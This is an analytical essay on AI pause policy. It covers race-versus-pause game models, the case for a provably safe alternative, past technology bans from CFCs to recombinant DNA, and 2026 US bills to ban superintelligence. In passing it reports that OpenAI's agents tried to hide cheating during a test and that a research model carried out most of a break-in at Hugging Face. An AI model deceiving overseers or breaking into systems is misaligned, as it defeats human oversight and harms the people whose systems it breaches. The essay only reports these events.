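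Research on a safer alternative could also make governments less ready to enforce a pause. Some of its results will make ordinary AI safer or more capable, and racers can use those too. In the worked example, if shared safety methods cut *r* from 30 to 20 percent, the value of racing alone rises from 10 to 40 and the safe path no longer holds. A race would then be less dangerous but more likely. Dalrymple acknowledged on the podcast that developers could use the extra capabilities his methods might bring without adopting the safety measures. Partly for this reason, he wanted the programme's machine-learning work done in a secure organisation with unusually strong governance.

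### Do other models agree?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same three bands in a more realistic game that runs over time. Two firms choose from moment to moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself, which means staying level with safety research once it catches up.

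Universal racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low or moderate, and permanent pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is moderate or high. Suppose that a firm's racing raises its profits at a rate of 20 percent a year, a rival's racing lowers them at 15 percent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas put the lower cutoff at (1 − 0.5) × (20 − 15), or 2.5 percent a year, and the upper cutoff at (1 − 0.5) × 20, or 10 percent a year. If safety research moves at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 4 percent.

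This supports the argument for an alternative, since firms need less fear to hold back when they would lose less growth by doing so. The warning about verification also applies here. When the risk grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can build models internally long before anyone else sees them, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before the others respond. The research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in was one of these internal models.

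*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between a moratorium and racing towards superintelligence, which carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of it. In this model, the states can sustain a moratorium without a safer alternative if they think losing control would be bad enough. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, must believe that losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Below that ratio, each prefers to race. Above a ratio of about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

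Much of the moratorium's appeal in this model, however, comes from assuming that it leads to safe superintelligence. States that pause still compete to build it, and the winner gets the full prize with no accident risk and no discount for the delay. If a pause instead brought neither state anything, and a state that broke it was sure to win, the model's threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7.

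A state could also continue development but put more effort into safety, an option that Roussel and colleagues leave for later work. They expect it to be rational only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone", which sounds much like the middle band. They also argue that governments have been moving towards the range where a moratorium makes sense, citing the open letters and opinion polls since 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries have set up. These show rising concern, but nobody has measured how large any government believes the risk is, so we can't tell whether the United States or China is now below, inside or above the band.

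### What a regulator can demand

Governments also have to persuade companies and voters at home. A regulator who demands a safer system nobody knows how to build is in effect demanding a halt, and companies will call it one. Once somebody has built such a system, the regulator can point to it and ask why others can't match it.

Dalrymple designed his programme partly around this problem. He wrote that very little research goes into quantitative safety guarantees because people commonly consider them "either impossible or impracticable". Each part of the programme set out to disprove one version of that belief: that nobody could write down what safety means in the real world, that a provably safe system could never compete with an ordinary one, and that businesses wouldn't use such a system even if it could compete.

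A demonstration would also give regulators a number to check. Nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a conclusion, such as a risk of death below one in 100,000 years. Dalrymple said on the podcast that experts could present similar figures to officials deciding whether an AI system may run. A halt would then have a condition for ending it that engineers could work towards, instead of the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement.

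He also thought the alternative would appeal to companies. At the time, most of their safety frameworks implied that they would stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. He offered them "an economic improvement" on stopping, which was to keep the model in a very secure container and use it only for problems with checkable answers. This is an improvement only for a company that would otherwise stop. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, so the offer would now appeal to companies only if a law threatened to make them stop.

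The same reasoning applies to governments. Dalrymple doubted that any state would entirely give up the prospect of 10 percent economic growth, but thought holding back would become viable if safe systems could still cover 15 percent of the economy. That figure is his guess, and the rest of the economy is a problem for the argument because, as he conceded, his approach can't produce a chatbot that answers any question or an AI worker that can replace a remote employee. If a safe system is proven able to balance an electricity grid, a regulator can demand the same standard of other grid controllers, but not of general-purpose models, which are the ones people want to pause.

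### Having a plan ready for a crisis

Even a government that ignores all this today might change its mind after a disaster. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then will shape what follows. The AI Futures Project published its scenario with this in mind. Alexander asks those who dislike the plan to consider what a frightened government would do without it.

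Alexander also wants the plan to serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician calls for a ban on data centres or for weaker safety rules, he thinks voters should ask where that policy is supposed to lead and whether the result would be as good. The plan also offers people who want AI to advance quickly the prospect of cures for cancer by 2035 and economic growth above 100 percent a year, which is faster than most enthusiasts expect from AI with no slowdown. In the terms of the worked game, Alexander is trying to make the safe path worth so much that nobody wants to leave it. But his growth figures are far more speculative than Dalrymple's 5 percent, and they will persuade only people who believe the forecasts behind them.

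The action against Anthropic in June 2026 gives Friedman's idea some support, since officials used export controls, which were a poor fit but already available. They lacked a law with clear thresholds and a procedure for lifting the order. A government can prepare those without any new kind of AI, so the argument for having a plan ready applies even without a safer technology.

The two overlap where a plan has to explain how the emergency ends. A temporary order needs only a repair to end it, such as Anthropic's new classifier. An order to stop developing superintelligence would soon raise the question of what comes next, and a government with no answer would find the order harder to defend each year. *What happens after we stop AI* argues instead for leaving that question until after the halt, because the public should have a say in the answer and will need time to learn enough about AI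 to give one. This is a fair point about who should decide, but it doesn't make the halt easier to defend in the meantime.

### A reason to wait

A promised alternative can also delay a pause. Opponents of regulation can argue that a ban would be premature because a better solution is on its way, without having to claim that AI is safe. They can repeat this argument every year as long as the research looks promising.

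Supporters of an alternative can supply such arguments without meaning to. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple said it was not yet time for any international agreement on AI, because nobody knew enough to settle the details. But he thought it urgent to develop chips that could enforce whatever agreement governments later reached. That order makes sense for an engineer, since hardware takes years to build. But a government that had put off negotiating until his safe route won general acceptance would still be waiting, and the programme now considers a timely consensus less likely, according to its revised thesis.

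Waiting for a safer alternative does a lot of harm if states could have kept a plain pause in the meantime. In the worked example, suppose racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, so each year of waiting loses an expected 10. The safe path is worth 25 more than a plain pause, so two states that could have kept a plain pause lose overall if they wait more than two and a half years for the safe path, ignoring whatever they gain from AI while they wait. If the risk they believe they face is too low for a plain pause to hold, they lose less by waiting, because they had no stable pause to delay. The objection is therefore most serious for governments that are already frightened enough to act.

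*Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* makes a related criticism of people who say a halt is too hard and propose safety tests instead. Tests are presumably meant to stop AI systems that fail them, so anyone who supports testing must also be prepared to stop. A safer alternative requires the same willingness, because companies could build both kinds of AI if governments would never shut down the more dangerous one.

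One reader of the essay replied that a policy can be hard for reasons other than enforcement. A full stop may be the easiest rule to enforce but the hardest to get adopted. The essay deliberately sets politics aside, while the case for an alternative is mainly political, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Another reader preferred "pivoting" to pausing, arguing that investors will fund some new technology and may as well have a safer one to choose. But investors can fund both, which again leaves the dangerous kind in place unless a law stops it.

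How much an alternative delays a pause depends on which comes first. If governments wait for the alternative, companies that want to keep racing benefit as long as it isn't quite ready. Those companies would have a strong reason to help build it if governments halted dangerous development first and made the alternative a condition for resuming. The second order is better, but it requires governments to act while the alternative is still only a promise. In the model, a promise can be enough, because the players stay on the safe path based on how long they believe it will take. Real governments would have to find that belief credible before seeing the finished technology.

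## Did bans on other technologies wait for a substitute?

Governments have often restricted a technology before anyone had a full replacement for it. But when people already depended on a product, lawmakers mostly set a deadline years ahead and expected industry to find a replacement by then. Immediate halts applied mainly to things that nobody yet sold or used widely.

Substitutes were in dispute when governments restricted CFCs, car exhaust, landmines and animal-tested cosmetics. Substitutes mattered much less in the other five cases in the table.

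| Case | What the rule restricted | What people gave up | Substitute at the time | Enforcement | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Making and trading ozone-depleting chemicals | Coolants, solvents, foams and sprays in daily use | Ready for some uses, years away for others | National laws, trade barriers against outsiders | Since 1989, growing stricter |
| US car exhausts, 1970 | Selling new cars above strict pollution limits | Cheaper, simpler engines | Prototypes | Fines of up to $10,000 per car | Still in force, but full limits came 5 to 18 years late |
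| Landmines, 1997 | Using, making or keeping anti-personnel mines | A cheap defensive weapon | Other weapons, which the US thought inadequate | National laws, public reporting | Since 1999, though five European members have left |
| Animal-tested cosmetics in the EU, 2013 | Selling cosmetics newly tested on animals | Some new ingredients | Tests for simple effects, none for the most complex | Safety files that officials can check | Since 2013 |
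| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | A weapon few armies had | Hardly needed | No inspections | Since 1998 |
| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Creating cloned babies | A possible route to parenthood | Fertility treatment and adoption, for most people | Criminal law in many countries | No confirmed birth so far |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Early research | None, though safer bacteria followed | Scientists' own agreement | About seven months |
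| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New US funding for some virus experiments | Some research | Safer experiments for some questions | Withheld grants | Just over three years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Creating mirror-image bacteria (a call, not a law) | Possible future uses | Mirror-image molecules without living cells | Funders and peer pressure | Nobody can make them yet |

### What the chemical industry could make in 1987

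Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators, and later in air conditioners, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

Almost every American spray-can company had stopped using CFCs by the time the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Spray cans caused about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals at the time, and they were also the easiest use to replace. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how a few American companies switched first, to other propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks, and then advertised against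 their competitors. Andersen and his colleagues helped to run the phase-out, so they are well informed but not neutral. The replacements were much cheaper, yet most of Europe kept using CFCs. European manufacturers denied that alternatives existed while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States, so an industry's claim that it has no alternative is weak evidence.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but shelved the work when regulation began to seem less likely. In 1986 it indicated that it could bring some to market in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The following year, a team of experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified suitable chemicals and estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to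 $1.75 a kilogram. The team also found that containing and recycling the existing chemicals would be cheaper and quicker than replacing them.

When two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, people knew which molecules might replace CFCs in refrigerators and roughly what they would cost. But companies still had to test them for toxicity and build factories. The treaty allowed for this. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the signatories agreed only to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. Some manufacturers accepted controls on condition that they could use less harmful "transitional" compounds while they developed long-term substitutes, according to teaching material from the Open University.

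DuPont changed its mind six months after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later the company called for a complete phase-out, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Company officials said an international scientific team had just found larger ozone losses than expected. DuPont was selling about $600 million worth of CFCs a year, a quarter of the world's supply. It already had substitutes for making foam packaging and cleaning circuit boards, and hoped to have some for refrigeration within five years. It warned that if those were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze. So DuPont endorsed the phase-out before it could replace its main product, although it expected to be able to.

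Development then went quickly. By the end of 1989, DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on HFCs, a new family of refrigerants, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. The first products appeared in 1991, and by the end of 1994 the company was making eight blends. Carmakers jointly promised to use one of these chemicals, HFC-134a, before regulators had approved it or anyone was producing it commercially. Andersen and colleagues say this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. Some uses went without a replacement for longer. A technical paper from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, written after the treaty, noted that nobody was yet testing a substitute for low-temperature refrigeration.

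In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021), the economist Eugenie Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. Dugoua found that after the Montreal Protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles rose by 500 percent. In a summary of the research, Dugoua writes that almost all of the science and innovation on CFC substitutes came after the treaty, and rejects the common story that alternatives were readily available before it.

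Patents and articles measure activity, so they can't show that nobody knew of these molecules before 1987, and the EPA's experts did know of them. Both accounts can be true if companies had candidate molecules before the treaty but little reason to turn them into products. For AI, this means a government may need to see that an alternative is plausible, but need not wait until it works, as in Dalrymple's model.

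By 2017, only about 15 percent of the old chemicals' uses had switched to HFCs, which are chemicals of the same kind. The rest had moved to different technologies or better containment, or people had stopped making the product. One reason is that an industry can use more of a chemical than it needs. For example, people used halons to put out fires, and some uses had no proven replacement. Countries still ended halon production in 1994, two years sooner than for any other ozone-depleting chemical. Tests and training exercises caused 90 percent of halon emissions, and users found that they could stop releasing the gas for these purposes. They also found that water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment.

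HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

The economics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. In 1988 the EPA estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of around $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost, even if the United States acted alone. The country therefore had no reason to cheat, whatever others did, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma that Bengio sees in AI. Countries less concerned about ozone loss still had reasons to join, because the treaty restricted trade with outsiders and, from 1990, paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching.

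Dugoua (2025) argues more hopefully, in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, that an agreement can itself lower costs by giving companies a reason to invent, after which governments can agree to do more. Game theory, by contrast, tends to predict that countries will sign agreements only when the costs are already low. The parties to the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened it as innovation lowered costs, and it went from halving a few ozone-depleting chemicals to eliminating nearly all of them.

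### Forcing carmakers to invent

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year than 1970 models did, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits, and the law was meant to make carmakers invent one that would. Such rules are called technology-forcing. A company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold without the required certificate, more than most cars cost.

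Engineers already knew of a device that might work, the catalytic converter, in which exhaust gases react on a coated surface and become less harmful. Factories and mines used catalysts to clean engine exhaust. But converters for ordinary cars had to survive years of heat and vibration, and the lead that refiners added to petrol ruined them. Meeting the standard would therefore also require a supply of unleaded petrol.

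The law let the EPA grant a one-year delay if carmakers had tried in good faith to comply and the technology was not available. The companies applied in 1972, and General Motors warned that enforcement could halt its production. The EPA refused, but a federal court told it to reconsider. The judges reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay could do great economic damage, while another year of somewhat dirtier cars would do comparatively little harm. In April 1973 the agency granted the delay and set weaker interim standards.

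Even the interim limits were strict enough to change the industry. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, and petrol stations had begun selling unleaded fuel. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which undermined the claim that no one could meet them. Congress and the EPA still allowed further delays. The full limit for unburnt fuel took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit a year later. Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides, and cars did not have to meet the original figure until the 1994 model year.

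The rule worked, in that it produced a technology the industry had been in little hurry to develop. But nobody seriously intended to close the car industry if the technology wasn't ready, so carmakers could expect an extension, and they got several. If a similar rule set AI developers a deadline to meet a safety standard, they too would have a reason to argue, as the deadline approached, that nobody could meet the standard.

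The court's reasoning would give the opposite result if the danger were catastrophic. One more year of exhaust fumes causes harm that a country can measure and reduce later. If a government thought another year of AI development could cause an irreversible disaster, it would expect wrongly granting a delay to do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. Cars also stayed on the road throughout, while a pause would stop dangerous AI work before a replacement existed. The Clean Air Act is therefore better evidence that a deadline can produce an alternative than that governments will halt an industry to get one.

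### Waiting for a better weapon, and for better tests

The United States has tried to join a ban only once it had a substitute. In 1994 President Clinton called on the United Nations to work towards eliminating anti-personnel landmines, which keep killing civilians long after a war ends. He wanted countries to give them up as they developed viable alternatives.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty without waiting for a substitute for antipersonnel mines. The treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The United States had left the negotiations after failing to win more time and an exception for Korea, where mines help defend the border. Clinton told the Pentagon to find alternatives, and in 1998 the government said it would join by 2006 if it found them.

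The United States never joined the mine ban treaty, and President Bush dropped the goal of joining in 2004. The army later fielded Spider, a system in which a soldier decides whether to set off each munition, but the deadline had already passed. Later presidents tightened the policy, loosened it and tightened it again, and in 2024 President Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The American search for a substitute fits the warning that a promised alternative can become a reason to wait, especially when the government that must adopt it also judges whether it is good enough.

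The United States has not signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but it largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War and stopped making them in 1997, so it gave up most of what the treaty forbids. Countries that joined without waiting for a substitute also found the ban easier when they felt safe. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines, and all five had left the treaty by early 2026. Many members never had a long border with a hostile neighbour, so their willingness to do without mines is weak evidence of what a frightened country would do.

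The European Union eventually stopped waiting for alternatives to testing cosmetics on animals. In 1993 it agreed that from 1998 it would ban the sale of cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals, provided scientists had developed satisfactory alternatives by then. They had not, and it postponed the ban twice. In 2003 it adopted a new timetable, which banned most sales of newly animal-tested cosmetics from 2009 and the rest from March 2013.

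By then, laboratories could test for some effects, such as skin irritation, without animals. They could not fully replace the tests that show whether a substance causes cancer, harms an unborn child or damages organs after long use. Experts advising the European Commission reported in 2011 that they could not estimate when replacements for these tests would be ready. The Commission could have proposed another delay, but let the ban take effect on time. It argued that a deadline would encourage research and that further delay would weaken the political signal.

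Here a government went ahead with a ban without a complete substitute, after waiting years for one. It was also an easy case, because companies could keep selling products made from the thousands of ingredients they had tested before the deadline. They mainly lost some of the new ingredients they might have introduced. The closest equivalent in AI would be a law that left existing models on the market but stopped developers from building more capable ones.

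The ban also doesn't prevent all animal testing of cosmetic ingredients. A separate EU law on chemicals can still require animal tests, for example to protect factory workers, and in 2023 an EU court confirmed that this applies even to substances used only in cosmetics.

### Halting what nobody yet depends on

The ban on blinding lasers is perhaps the clearest example of one that needed no substitute. By the early 1990s several countries were working on portable lasers that could permanently destroy a soldier's eyesight. In October 1995 governments added a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. The protocol bars countries from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled a laser rifle programme the same month.

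The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, but armies lost little by accepting it. They could still shoot enemy soldiers, and they kept nearly all laser technology, including lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause by accident.

The 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, caused a similar reaction. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby that is a genetic copy of another person. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. There is still no binding worldwide ban. The UN adopted a non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning in 2005 by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, partly because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The United States has no federal law specifically against reproductive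 cloning.

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, which suggests that a taboo can work even where the law has gaps, but other factors also discouraged human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and any doctor who tried the method on people would probably have caused many miscarriages and deformities. Fertility treatment, donors and adoption could help most people who wanted children. Human cloning also offered little profit, and no army wanted it.

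The campaign against mirror life began earlier in the technology's development. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules that twist in the opposite direction to those in existing life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such organisms, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that these would not be dangerous. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and supported continued work on mirror-image molecules, which might make useful drugs.

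As with superintelligence, researchers called for restraint on mirror life over a danger that nobody had yet observed. But few laboratories wanted to make mirror bacteria, and hardly anyone expected to profit from them. A company that stopped pursuing superintelligence, by contrast, would give up what it believes will be the most valuable product in history.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. In these experiments, scientists alter a virus to see whether it becomes more dangerous or spreads more easily. At first, 21 existing projects stopped, but officials later let ten of them continue.

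The government had planned how the pause would end. Advisers weighed the risks and benefits, and funding resumed in December 2017 under a new system that required officials to review each risky proposal. This system was a procedure rather than a safer technology. Some scientists had argued that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions, but the government did not wait for agreement on this before starting or ending the pause. The government could stop only research it funded, so a private company or a foreign laboratory could have continued. An AI pause that only withheld government grants would miss nearly all frontier development.

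### Safer bacteria as a way out

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA comes closest to the sequence supporters of safer AI might hope for. Researchers stopped first, then used a safer alternative to help them start again. Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms, usually by putting them into bacteria that copy them. Scientists worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, for instance, might escape and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all complied.

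The group also called a conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Scientists there agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers such as sealed cabinets, and some experiments would also require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had such bacteria yet, so those experiments had to wait.

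Many at the conference expected someone to produce the bacteria within weeks, but it took Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama more than a year. Their strain needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory, and it died when exposed to bile, which is present in the human gut. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules requiring that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted genes alive outside the laboratory. The institutes approved the strain later that year.

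The scientists could stop without a substitute, but they needed one to resume some of their work safely. Even before anyone had built it, the idea of a substitute made people believe the moratorium could end. The group was also small, and only a handful of laboratories could do the work. Commercial pressure had barely begun, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

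Their safety problem was also much simpler than the one AI developers face. A biologist can count how many bacteria survive in a dish, and the bacteria don't behave differently because someone is testing them. AI researchers have no agreed estimate of how likely an AI system is to escape control, and no reliable way to measure it. The rules on recombinant DNA loosened over the following years as experiments continued without the feared accidents. Those experiments took place under restrictions, and a complete halt would have prevented researchers from learning from them.

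### What the comparison leaves out

Nine cases are too few to support a statistical claim, and people who write about technological restraint naturally choose cases where it happened. To learn whether a substitute makes a ban more likely, researchers would also need a list of bans that governments considered and rejected, with the state of the alternatives in each case, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

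Some attempts to restrict technologies have failed or made slow progress. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and the ban held while bombing from the air was impractical. When they tried to renew it in 1907, after the first aeroplanes had flown, Germany, France and other powers refused to sign, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. Efforts to put nuclear weapons under international control failed in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union wanted one. Climate treaties have moved far more slowly than the ozone treaty, partly because fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs.

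These failures suggest that a technology's value matters at least as much as whether it has a substitute. At DuPont's prices, worldwide CFC sales were about $2.4 billion a year. Many larger industries relied on the chemicals, but a company could redesign its refrigerators and keep selling them. Blinding lasers and cloned babies had few serious buyers, and the governments that banned them weren't giving up the 100 percent annual economic growth or decisive military advantage that some people expect from superintelligence.

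Those are promises, though, and governments don't have to believe them. If governments banned superintelligent systems before voters had used one, voters would lose nothing they already had, just as nobody had to give up mirror bacteria. The historical pattern would then favour an early ban, rather than the deadline and replacement needed once offices, hospitals and armies could not do without the technology.

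### Does the ozone treaty tell us anything about AI?

Two participants in an online debate about an AI pause disagreed over how much such cases prove. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that the ban on chemical weapons does not make a global pause more plausible. She wrote that human-level AI would be "almost by definition, the most useful invention ever created", and she expected countries to race for it as they had raced for the atomic bomb. Belrose worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and was much more optimistic than most pause supporters about making AI safe.

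David Manheim, a policy researcher, replied in the comments that countries had managed something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which mostly kept nuclear weapons from spreading, although many people would have thought this impossible. He accused Belrose of attacking a temporary pause by a few countries, when Manheim wanted limits on dangerous systems as a step towards a negotiated global agreement. Belrose answered that calling a pause a step towards a treaty didn't mean the treaty would follow, and that governments might be left with a pause among too few countries.

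Belrose and Manheim disagreed even more about what a successful pause would bring. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked, because she thought it would very likely need a form of global government. She put the risk of extinction from a failure to align AI at only 1 or 2 percent. Manheim pointed out that nuclear agreements had not produced a world dictatorship, and that a treaty with inspections is very different from a new world body with its own military powers. No treaty in the table created anything like a world government, which supports him on this point. But none of those treaties had to control a technology that everyone expected to decide the balance of power, so they can't rule out her fear.

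Another commenter offered to bet Manheim up to $1,000 that nobody in the past 150 years had effectively banned a "very powerful, short term useful, profitable or military" technology. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty. CFCs were useful and profitable, and industry had to replace them with something more expensive. He admitted that neither example was exactly what the commenter had in mind.

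CFCs meet most of the description, but they weren't powerful in the sense that mattered to the commenter. A country that kept using them got slightly cheaper refrigerators but no influence over its rivals. The cloning example is even weaker, because the UN declaration Manheim cited has no legal force.

Both examples were weaker than his argument that a moratorium on unsafe AI would be less restrictive than the ozone treaty because it would still allow any system whose developer could show that it was safe. He also denied that dangerous AI was valuable, comparing it to Russian roulette. That comparison is persuasive to someone who already accepts the danger. CFCs, however, were dangerous and profitable for half a century, and DuPont defended them until the evidence of damage became overwhelming. An AI system could likewise earn a lot of money before it did any visible harm.

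Neither side mentioned that ozone loss is also more gradual than some AI risks. A country that halved its CFC production did roughly half as much damage, so governments could start with a modest cut and strengthen it as substitutes improved. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, halving the number of AI projects might only delay it. Scientists also measured the loss of ozone over Antarctica before the treaty, while an AI treaty might have to come before any comparable proof.

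The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be the more useful precedent for people who want to offer governments an alternative. It promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let five powers keep their arsenals. A pause might similarly allow safer AI. Nearly every country joined the treaty, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have the bomb.

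Civilian nuclear technology could also help a country build weapons. India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Similarly, if a safer kind of AI ran on the same chips as the dangerous kind, inspectors would need to check how the chips were being used.

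## Will lawmakers and voters back a pause with no alternative on offer?

In September 2026, some legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would ban superintelligence without waiting for a safer kind of AI. Neither bill has its government's support, and the officials who reject a ban mostly argue that their country has to lead in AI. Most other legislators who want tighter control have proposed checking frontier models one at a time, which would let development continue.

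### The American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the senator's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to send it their plans before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

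The pause on advanced AI would end once the department had opened and written its rules, whether or not anybody had found a safer way to build AI. The American pause on risky virus research ended similarly in 2017, with a new review procedure. This kind of condition gives companies that want to resume a reason to help set up the department. But the department might write weak rules and end the pause early, or a hostile Congress might refuse to fund it and leave the pause with no end.

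The bill's permanent ban includes no conditions for lifting it, unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. As the bill's sponsors describe it, the ban would remain even after a proof of safety unless Congress amended the law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Frontier models already outperform most people on many kinds of test, so a court might decide that the ban covers products now on sale. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

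The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so this ability already exists. Casar, who was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, said the bill would not pause all AI, but its wording may stop more than its sponsors intend.

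Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Republicans control Congress, and its members have struggled to agree even on much milder rules. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A new kind of AI would only partly address their objection, because it concerns what rivals would do.

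Any bill this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. According to Reason, Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

Sanders had earlier introduced a blunter bill in the U.S. Senate, on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. This halt would also end through legislation, whether or not a safer technology exists.

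Other members of Congress want federal officials to have the power to stop a particular model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, says federal officials could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

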